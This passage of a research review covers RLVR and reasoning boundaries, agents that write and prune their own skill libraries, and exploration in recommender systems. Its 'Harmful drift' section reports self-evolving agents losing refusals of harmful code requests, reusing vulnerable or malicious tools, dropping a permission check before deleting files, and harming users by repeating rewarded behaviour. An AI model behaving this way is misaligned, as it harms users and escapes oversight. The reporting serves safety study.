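The averages also hide large differences between problems. The base model for ProRL solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The models that Yang studied improved on average on most of the hard problems. Their deficit at large k came from the 2 to 3 percent of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, it usually still got the problem wrong.

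Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is probably close to 100 percent. Further training can barely raise that figure, but it can crowd out other solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of maths problems, with eight attempts at each. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

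Another run updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would not have updated the model on these problems, because it compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group, and here all the rewards were the same. This run instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without any comparison. The model learned to avoid its usual mistakes, which left more probability for other answers.

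Their final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much practice on each problem could still raise pass@k, and skips problems where it would add little. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
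| Boundary gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 53.3 to 63.3 percent means three more problems solved. The method also lowers pass@1, so it is better suited to users who can check many answers than to those who will read only one.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total it can solve stays about the same. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 percent of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent that the base model could not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more became unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a constant 0.2 percent success rate on a problem has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40 percent chance of succeeding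 at least once in the next 256 attempts.

### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Nobody knows exactly which solutions were in the original training data of ordinary language models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied RLVR with problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

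On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, their pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points and improved on all the longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard did not have this consistent effect.

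The models also needed some earlier exposure to a subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same kinds of problems in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When simple examples from the second setting made up at most 0.1 percent of the original training data, RLVR failed to extend the models' skills to that setting. With 1 percent, RLVR succeeded even on the longest problems.

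A model may be able to perform every step of a solution but never combine them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle of the form A/B + C and all longer puzzles built from it, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use the pattern. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so on the right puzzles.

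*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar effect in models that had learned the separate skills but not the combined task. After RLVR, these models outperformed their earlier versions at up to 512 attempts. When a model had instead memorised examples of the combined task before RLVR, the earlier version could match the RLVR-trained one within 32 attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) combines these findings into three cases. If a model sometimes writes complete solutions, RLVR makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, RLVR can teach the combination only if a complete solution turns up during training. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small language models, some could reliably perform every step but learned nothing from RLVR because they never produced a complete solution.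 A modest number of worked examples fixed this, and RLVR then produced large gains.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two. The base model would also find the solution with unlimited attempts, so training has added no new ability under the strict definition of a capability boundary in the first section. But with only 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves a problem that the base model almost certainly would not. Qu recommends defining the boundary by a feasible number of attempts, which is more useful in practice, but the boundary then moves when computing gets cheaper.

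Evidence from the models' internal workings is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. Both findings can be right, since a network may keep its old representation of errors while other features change.

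Most of these experiments, including those from 2026, used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and models much stronger than any of these now exist. The results of Yue and colleagues are best read as a description of early 2025 training methods, and they do not set a limit on what later models can learn.

### Remedies

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes common solutions more reliable. Entropy bonuses and diversity rewards mainly help preserve rare solutions, while hints and teacher data help the model discover new ones.

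An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, but most tokens are wrong in any given place. If the bonus gave each token a 0.1 percent chance of being nonsense, 99 percent of answers with 5,000 tokens would contain at least one mistake. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore applies the bonus selectively, and reports better results than earlier entropy methods. Another approach raises the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 0.2, an update stops encouraging a token that had a probability of 0.01 once that probability reaches 0.012. NVIDIA used 0.4, which lets the probability reach 0.014.

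*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that give a bonus to answers that have rarely appeared before or that differ from others in the same batch. Such a bonus can keep a model using an unusual method, but unusual wrong answers are easy to produce, so the bonus must be small enough that correctness still matters more.

Graded difficulty keeps the model practising on problems it solves some of the time. At a success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight attempts give no signal, compared with 92 percent at a success rate of 1 percent. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses a program that generates new puzzles and adjusts their difficulty as the model improves. On one task, its model scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the other methods, which had stopped improving. This works well when a program can generate problems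 at any level, but no such program exists for most research questions.

Partial credit can also help. NVIDIA scored code by the share of tests it passed, so two failed programs could get different rewards. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models can learn some programming puzzles they failed in all 128 attempts before training, but they don't learn them from standard training with right-or-wrong rewards.

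Hints make rare solutions more frequent. Suppose a proof needs four ideas, and the model has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. It completes the proof once in 10,000 attempts on average. If it is given the first two ideas, it succeeds once in 100, and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from 0.08 to 7.7 percent. *POPE* (2026) gives models the opening of a correct solution but does not train them to reproduce that opening.

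The model may learn to solve the problem only when it has the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with importance weights like those used in off-policy evaluation. The weights steer the update back towards what the model should do without the hint. On standard maths tests, the method improved average accuracy by 3.9 percentage points over GRPO.

Training on teacher data goes further by giving the model complete solutions from a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combine a small amount of this data with graded difficulty. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every problem and chose 20 problems that it had solved only after many attempts or not at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20, then trained it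 further with GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This result fits the claim by Yue and colleagues that a teacher can add abilities that RLVR alone does not. But a teacher can only pass on abilities it has. The strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so its developers must rely on human experts or on the model's own attempts.

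### What models forget

Learning a new task often makes a model worse at old ones. RLVR seems to cause less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two methods across several tasks and model families. Models trained with RLVR performed well on the new tasks with much less forgetting, mainly because they trained on their own outputs.

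*RL's Razor* (2025) separated the effect of training on the model's own data from the effect of penalising wrong answers, since RLVR does both. It compared four methods on science questions, one for each combination of the two factors. Models trained on their own data forgot less, with or without penalties. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies.

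Suppose a model can answer a question correctly either in its own style, which it uses 30 percent of the time, or in a teacher's style, which it uses 0.01 percent of the time. If it learns to use only its own style, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 1.2. If it learns to use only the teacher's, the divergence is 9.2. Training on its own answers tends to lead the model to the solution with the smaller divergence.

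Supervised training can provide some of the same benefit. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while mixing in some of their own earlier answers. Without these answers, one 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks. It lost only 2.3 points when the replayed answers amounted to 1 percent of the earlier data, and 0.7 points at 10 percent. Replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked less well than replaying the original training examples.

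A model that forgets less can still lose some of its rare solutions. Studies of forgetting usually measure average scores on other tasks, which can stay the same while pass@256 falls. Yang found almost the opposite ranking when he trained versions of one small maths model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, while the one trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

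## Software agents that write their own tools and memories

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and selects the model's input text. Many harnesses let the model store programs, instructions and notes and use them in later tasks, so it can gain abilities without further training. Developers call a stored program or set of instructions a skill, and a collection of skills a library.

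Here the choice set visibly grows, because each new skill is one more program the agent can call. Saving a program can make the agent more reliable, even if the model could in principle write it again from scratch. Suppose a task needs four routines, and the model writes each one correctly 70 percent of the time. It gets all four right in 24 percent of attempts. With three of them already saved and tested, it has to write only the fourth, so it succeeds 70 percent of the time.

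Notes mostly change the agent's information. A note that customers like refunds can change what a customer-service agent chooses, but it doesn't let the agent do anything new.

### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players work their way up from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones. The model was GPT-4, and its weights never changed. The agent repeated these steps:

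1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed.
2. The harness finds the five saved skills whose descriptions best match the task, and GPT-4 writes a program that can call them.
3. The harness runs the program in the game and reports any errors, and GPT-4 revises it.
4. A second GPT-4 agent judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness saves the program with a description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent tries another task.

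Past successes therefore affect both the programs the agent can call and the tasks it attempts next. They also change the game itself, since an agent with iron in its inventory can make things that another agent can't. To separate the library from the inventory, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world, and kept only the library. The table shows the average number of rounds the agent needed in successful runs, out of three runs per task:

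| Task in a new world | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one run failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Another agent, AutoGPT, failed at all four tasks on its own but completed three of them at least once with Voyager's library. Each task was run only three times, but both comparisons favour the library. The library helped less at the start of the original game, when there was little to reuse. Voyager needed 11 rounds to make stone tools with the library and 9 without it.

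### Agents that test and revise their skills

Many agents now store each skill as a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the folder if the skill looks useful. A poor description can therefore keep a good skill out of the agent's consideration set, even though the skill is in the library.

In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent improves such skills by trial and error. It runs a task with the current version of a skill, reads the logs to find out why attempts failed, and writes one or two new versions. In one case, it traced a failed export of a 3D scene to a single action and added a script that did the export correctly. The agent tests each new version and submits it to a separate reviewer, which sees the evidence but not the agent's reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that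 change nothing important or that the agent never opens. The agent then chooses a version to build on, or stops.

The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, which the agent improves in the same way. Improving these instructions raised the pass rate on 83 varied computer tasks from 55.9 to 60.7 percent. The agent can't edit the scoring, so it can't raise its results by making the tests easier.

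### Self-written and human-written skills

Tao and colleagues compared several sources of skills on these tasks, using the same model, GPT-6 Luna:

| Source of the skills | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5% |
| The agent, just before the task | 42.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| The agent, with testing and review | 60.7% |

The tasks come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Human-written skills helped every combination and raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the tasks. Its pass rate was then 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than without any skills. Judging from the logs, the agent seems to have done worse because it never found some of its skills, writing them took effort away from the task,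 and some contained mistakes stated with confidence.

The survey *SoK* (2026) attributes the success of self-written skills in Minecraft to automatic checking. A Minecraft program visibly produces a pickaxe or fails to, whereas an agent that writes advice about financial analysis may get no sign that the advice is wrong. The results of Tao and colleagues fit this explanation, since their agent could test its skills on tasks that a program scored. They say their method is suitable only where such scoring is reliable.

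Human-written skills also remained better in some fields. In cybersecurity, agents passed 68.6 percent of tasks with them and 51.4 percent with the skills from *Skill∞*; in finance, they passed 37.8 and 26.7 percent. A human-written library gives the agent the same options whatever it did before, so the agent's early mistakes can't change which skills are available later.

### When a larger library gets worse

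Adding skills doesn't always help. In *Selm* (2026), a spreadsheet agent with five skills scored 17.5 percent on one set of tasks, and its score didn't change when it gained five more. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and the score rose to 30 percent. Since the system made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one helped.

An agent may fail to find the right skill in its library. *Skill++* (2026) attributes 70 percent of selection errors in a growing library to similar, overly general or duplicate skills. Suppose a harness shows the model the five skills that best match a task, and the library contains six near-copies of a skill for tidying up dates. If all six rank above the currency converter that the task needs, the harness leaves the converter out. *Skill++* rewrites the description of each new skill to distinguish it from similar ones, which nearly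 eliminates cases where a similar new skill displaces the right one.

Faulty skills also accumulate. In a *SkillOps* (2026) test, one method's success rate fell from 41.1 percent with 500 skills to 35.9 percent with 2,000, while two other methods' rates barely changed. The larger libraries also had a higher share of faulty skills, so size alone may not explain the fall.

Repeated editing can damage skills that used to work well. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for individual cells such as P6 and Q6. Each fix addressed a real failure, but most future spreadsheets won't have the same problem in the same cell. Other edits overwrote useful instructions.

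Most systems therefore also remove skills. A training run in *SkillFlow* (2026) created about 63 skills and kept 11. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for managing skills in agents that improve machine-learning programs over 50 or 100 attempts. Deleting any skill that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row raised scores by an average of 4.1 percent. Turning successful skills into permanent instructions raised them by 3.0 percent, and merging similar skills by 2.2 percent.

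The deletion rule can produce something like the hot stove effect, since an agent may delete a good skill that it never tried because the description was unconvincing. The agent can write the skill again if it meets the same problem. A removal can be harder to undo under the rules in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which permanently exclude skills that proved harmful and reject new skills that closely resemble them. If the system removes a currency converter because of one wrong formula, it may later reject the corrected version as too similar.

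An agent's memory of its own attempts also affects its performance. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the simplest harness discards the oldest attempts when it reaches that limit. Tam and colleagues instead kept a short summary of every attempt and let the agent reopen any of them in full. This raised scores by an average of 8.6 percent, while a single running summary raised them by only 0.3 percent. An agent with the running summary may know that several approaches failed without being able to check how.

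### Models of a changing action set

Most formal models of changing action sets describe systems that receive new actions from outside. In one such model, Chandak and colleagues assume that every possible action is a point in a space where nearby actions have similar effects. For a tutoring system, the actions might be lessons, and the dimensions of the space might be topic, difficulty and length. The system's policy chooses a point in this space, and a second component translates the point into one of the available lessons. When new lessons arrive, the system mainly needs to adjust the second component.

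Chandak and colleagues prove that the best policy with the current actions loses at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy that could use every possible action. Here γ is the discount factor, R the largest possible reward per step, ε a measure of the gaps between available actions, and ρ a limit on how quickly effects change with distance. If γ is 0.9 and ρε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9R, less than the largest reward for a single step. If ρε is above about 0.22, the bound exceeds the largest difference that any two policies could have, so it says nothing.

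If new actions keep arriving and can come from anywhere in the space, the loss shrinks to zero. An agent that writes its own skills may not meet this condition, because it writes skills for the tasks it attempts and tends to attempt tasks that suit the skills it already has. For example, a Minecraft agent that avoids water may never write a fishing program, however many other programs it writes.

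Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, also consider action sets that shrink. Their example is a robot hand that gains two fingers in an upgrade or loses one to damage. The robot learns a general representation of actions, and when its options change, it adds or blocks outputs without replacing the whole policy. They assume that an action has the same effect in every set that contains it. This assumption fails when an agent rewrites a skill but keeps its name, because the same call now does something different.

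In these models, the changes come from designers, suppliers or accidents. Chandak and colleagues contrast their model with one from 2017 that comes closer to an endogenous choice set. That system asks people for new actions in the situations where new actions would help most, so its requests affect which actions it gets. In *AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026), the available steps depend on which steps a group of agents has already completed or skipped, but people supply the skills.

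The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) instead treats the library as part of the agent's state and each change to it as a learning step. In the notation used earlier, A(h) then contains the agent's basic actions plus the skills it has stored after history h. This captures how past actions affect later options, but doesn't give a simple rule for when to write a new skill. The search index assumed that a search's results didn't depend on how known options had performed. Here, an agent builds new skills out of old ones, so a bad early skill can make later ones worse.

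### Harmful drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself make it behave in unintended or harmful ways. They tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it worked on software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of its strategies. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent when it was given the saved strategies. The share for which it did what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases in the second test, it neither refused nor succeeded.

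The model's weights were the same in both tests, so an evaluator who tested only the model would have missed the change. The comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of giving the model longer instructions.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate memories. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or someone else with a stake in the outcome. In one medical case, a model offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound, because calming replies had earned good ratings before. The researchers wrote the 40 histories by hand, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such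 a memory on its own.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, keep the best, and decide how many to try. If the agents judge variants by the wrong target, trying more makes them converge faster on the wrong behaviour, even as their measured performance keeps improving.

Saved tools can spread a mistake across many tasks. Suppose 5 percent of the programs an agent writes have a security flaw. If it writes a new program for each of 100 tasks, about five tasks will have the flaw. If it writes one program and reuses it for all 100, there is a 5 percent chance that every task has the flaw; otherwise none do. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 percent of cases. When the agents searched for tools online, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones almost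 93 percent of the time.

Later work has looked for the same problems in other systems. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers removed a memory they had designed to resemble the result of earlier drift. The pattern was similar with a more realistic memory system. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmful household instructions after they have gained experience only from harmless household tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that selection can also remove safeguards. For example, an agent that keeps the tools that finish tasks fastest may drop the one that asks for permission before deleting files.

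### Equal scores with different histories

The order of tasks can decide which skills an agent keeps in its library. Suppose an agent saves a new skill only if nothing similar is already there, and never revises old ones. If its first invoices come from America, it saves a program that reads 3/4 as 4 March. When British invoices arrive, a program that reads 3/4 as 3 April looks too similar to save. An agent that saw the British invoices first would save only the British version. On a test with equal numbers of American and British invoices, both agents would score about the same, but a company with only American customers should prefer the first.

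*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a similar example about people who work with AI. Suppose an office handles 25 equally common types of case. Its AI always solves 20 of them and never solves the other five. A new employee can solve ten of those 20 types and one of the other five.

The office can work in two ways. In AI-led work, the office uses the AI's answer, and the employee learns only about types of case that the AI can solve. In independent work, she tries each case herself before the office combines her answer with the AI's. This lowers the payoff by 0.06 per case, where a correct answer is worth 1, but she can also learn the types that the AI gets wrong.

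Under either arrangement, she continues until she can solve 17 of the 25 types, so her accuracy is 68 percent. After AI-led work, she still knows only one type that the AI can't solve. After independent work, she knows an average of 2.7. The expected value of the next case is then:

| Her previous work | Her accuracy alone | Next case AI-led | Next case independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led | 68% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
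| Independent | 68% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The office has the same two options after either history, but her past work has changed which one is better. An evaluator who knew only her accuracy couldn't choose between the two options.

The reversal comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. If she learned as much about the AI's weak spots during AI-led work, the two histories would have the same effect. In a version where each history lasted 30 cases, Heydari tried 135 combinations of settings, and 23 produced a reversal. A good enough warning system would also remove the reversal. If a free warning caught 80 percent of the AI's failures and gave false alarms on 20 percent of the other cases, the best plan after either history would be to check only the cases with a warning.

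Her knowledge also depends on the AI she works with. If the office switched to another AI that was just as accurate but failed on five different types, the employee with the AI-led history would be more useful for independent work. A similar problem arises when a developer puts a new model into an agent with an old library. *Beyond Gain* (2026) notes that a skill's value depends on what the model can already do. In the study by Tam and colleagues, the weakest of three models selected six or seven skills per attempt, while the strongest selected about one every two attempts.

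### Reset, snapshot and long-run tests

A score for such an agent therefore describes a combination of model, harness, library and memory at a particular time. Evaluators can test this combination in several ways:

| Test | What happens to the library | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The evaluator empties it | What the agent can do at the start |
| Frozen snapshot | The agent can use it but not change it | What the agent can do now |
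| Long run | The agent keeps adding to it and changing it | How the agent develops |

Studies differ in what they reset. *Voyager* reset the world but kept the library. Tam and colleagues emptied the library before each task, so their results show how agents learn from repeated attempts at one problem, but not how they carry skills to another.

The difference between a snapshot and a reset test shows how much the current library helps or harms. Shao and colleagues found the fall in refusals this way. The comparison can't show what the agent would have become with different experience. Heydari makes the same point about people. Taking the AI away from someone who has used it for a year reveals what they can do now, but not what they would have learned without it. To compare two ways of working, an evaluator has to start both from the same point and let each produce its own history.

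Tests over long runs are less common. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark with the same name as the training method above, compares itself with five others and finds that none of them tests whether agents accumulate and reuse skills over a series of tasks. Li's survey adds that agents in this benchmark sometimes used their skills frequently but gained little from them, so the number of times an agent calls a skill is a poor measure of whether the skill helps.

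Shao and colleagues followed one agent for 100 rounds and gave it the same ten test questions every ten rounds. With ten questions, a single changed answer moves the score by 10 percentage points, so a small drift would be hard to detect. A single long run also can't show how much the order of tasks matters, because even 1,000 tasks in one order produce only one history. To measure that, an evaluator has to run copies of the agent through the tasks in different orders.

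Copying also keeps the test from changing the agent, which might otherwise save notes about the test questions. It also lets evaluators see how further learning would change the agent. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) studies language models that look the same on current measures but respond differently to further training. Suppose a developer must choose between two ways to continue for 12 steps. Trying each for four steps, discarding both trials and restarting with the better option for the full 12 takes 20 steps. Trying each for eight and continuing the better copy for the last four also takes 20, but makes each trial twice as long. Wang tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters. The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that learns by adding to its library, provided its trials have no lasting effects outside the copy, such as sent emails.

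## Recommender systems that learn from what they chose to show

A recommender system selects which videos, products or posts to show each user. It chooses among items that other people make, unlike an agent that writes its own tools. It predicts how a user would respond to each item and shows the items with the highest predictions. Users can respond only to what they see, and developers retrain the system on those responses. An item with a low prediction that nobody sees gets no responses that could raise its prediction, so it remains unseen.

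Suppose 30 percent of viewers finish an established video. The system predicts that 20 percent would finish a new video, but the true figure is 40 percent. It shows the established video every time, so it never gets the data to correct its prediction. Unlike the hot stove effect, this can happen without an initial bad result.

In large systems, a first stage picks a few hundred or thousand candidates from the catalogue, and a ranking model then orders them. An item that the first stage passes over is missing from the ranking model's choice set. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards. One first-stage method follows random links between images and boards. Older images have more links because more people have saved them, so the method finds them more often. The ranking model also relied on past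 engagement, so it tended to underrate new images and overrate old ones. Pinterest gave more weight to links that lead to unexplored images. It also hid some of the engagement data during training, which made the model rely more on the images themselves.

Early studies of this loop relied on simulation and theory. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that trained on data their own recommendations had shaped. Users' choices became more alike but no more useful to them. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues analysed "degenerate feedback loops", in which a recommender and its user reinforce each other's choices. Such models depend on assumptions about how people respond, so they cannot establish the size of the effects on a real platform.

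### Missing data, changed users and changed supply

A user's feed may become narrower because the system lacks data on other things she would like, because earlier recommendations changed her tastes, or because creators stopped making some kinds of item that too few people saw. Only the loss of creators removes options from the system's choice set outright. Showing her unfamiliar items can fill a gap in the data, but it won't bring back a creator who has quit.

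Missing data and changed tastes are hard to tell apart, even in a randomised experiment. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told people to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The treated group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night during the campaign week, and still spent 3.6 percent more eight weeks later.

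Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that these users' responses to the reminders corrected this. For weeks afterwards, games, anime and sports took up a larger share of treated users' feeds, and books and farming a smaller one. But the feeds could have changed in the same way if the reminders had given users a new taste for celebrities, because the recommender would have adapted to it. Treated users also watched a higher share of what the system recommended in almost every category, which fits either explanation.

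The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The boost raised the share of users who received a reminder by only 16 percentage points. To produce an effect this large, one short video would have had to nearly double late-night use among those additional users.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, a platform gives a new system to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. This worked for the sleep reminders because the recommender keeps a separate profile of each user. But when the recommender learns that a new video is good, it can recommend that video to users in both groups.

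Suppose the new system reserves some places for unfamiliar videos. Many of these videos are poor, which lowers its users' engagement by 0.1 percent. Once the system discovers the good ones, they raise engagement by 0.5 percent in both groups, because the groups share the same videos and data. The test then shows a loss of 0.1 percent, even though launching the system would produce a net gain of 0.4 percent.

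A small test also produces too little exploration. Suppose a full launch would give each of 10 million new videos 100 exploratory views. If a test with 5 percent of users spreads their exploratory views across all 10 million videos, each video gets only five.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved both problems on a large Google short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users see only one 5 percent slice of the videos, and a control group of the same size sees only a different slice. Each new video in the example again gets 100 views, and the control group can't benefit from the other group's discoveries. Videos by the same creator usually stay in the same slice.

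The main outcome was the size of the discoverable corpus, the number of videos that get more than X positive responses within a period Y after exploration ends. A video loses its reserved places once it has enough positive responses. Only later responses count, because otherwise the system could raise the number just by showing new videos more often.

The control group used the existing recommender, and the treatment group's system reserved places for new and little-seen videos:

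| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gains at the highest thresholds suggest that exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The difference in seven-day counts also widened over time because creators in the treatment group made more discoverable videos than those in the control group. Exploration therefore affected the supply of videos as well as the data about them.

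The effect of exploration depends heavily on the method. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking model that sometimes favoured videos with uncertain predictions but reserved no places for them. It increased the two seven-day counts by only 5.3 and 5.7 percent.

### Whether a larger pool helps users

Having more videos succeed doesn't necessarily make users happier, since the same attention might just be spread across more videos. To test this, Su and colleagues shrank the pool for four weeks by hiding a random share of videos from each user in the treatment group, with a different selection for each user. The first stage nominated extra candidates to make up for the hidden ones. If 20 percent of videos were hidden, for example, it would nominate 125 candidates to leave 100.

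The number of satisfied daily users fell when Su and colleagues hid videos at random, and it fell further when they hid more. The loss also grew over the four weeks of the test. They infer that a larger pool would increase satisfaction, though they note that the benefit may level off. The test supports this inference only indirectly, because hiding videos at random removes some established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that the system would otherwise have missed.

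The researchers found more direct evidence that better data helps. Both groups in an A/B test usually share one set of training data, so the researchers trained one model on records from a system that explored and another on records from a system that did not. They then used both models in the same non-exploring recommender. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage grew over three months.

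### Later field experiments

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of split at YouTube. Its system gives each new video an infinite exploration bonus, so it tries the video before any that it already has data on. The system enlarged the discoverable corpus but reduced user engagement by 0.05 percent. Fast feedback limited this loss. In a separate test, adding 40 minutes to the delay before the system learned from a response cut the total reward from explored videos by 23 percent, because the system showed poor videos for longer.

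A good video can also fail because the system shows it to the wrong people first. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the share of viewers each new video satisfies. The system withholds the video from anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that estimate. If a video has satisfied 40 of its first 100 viewers, and the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the cutoff is about 30 percent. If it has satisfied four of its first ten, the cutoff is about 14 percent because the estimate is less certain. In a test that split both users and videos, this rule reduced exploratory views by 20 percent and increased the number of recommendable videos by 10 percent.

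The same team's *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting how many exploratory views each item needs. Items likely to succeed with little help get fewer views, and borderline ones get the maximum. Even unpromising items get some, in case the prediction is wrong.

The Chinese platform Kwai also splits both users and creators, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). Pinterest considered and rejected this design. Gudmundsson and colleagues object that dividing every kind of content across search and several feeds would cost too much, that a small part of the catalogue gives a poor measure of users' experience, and that the harm to users limits how many tests can run at once.

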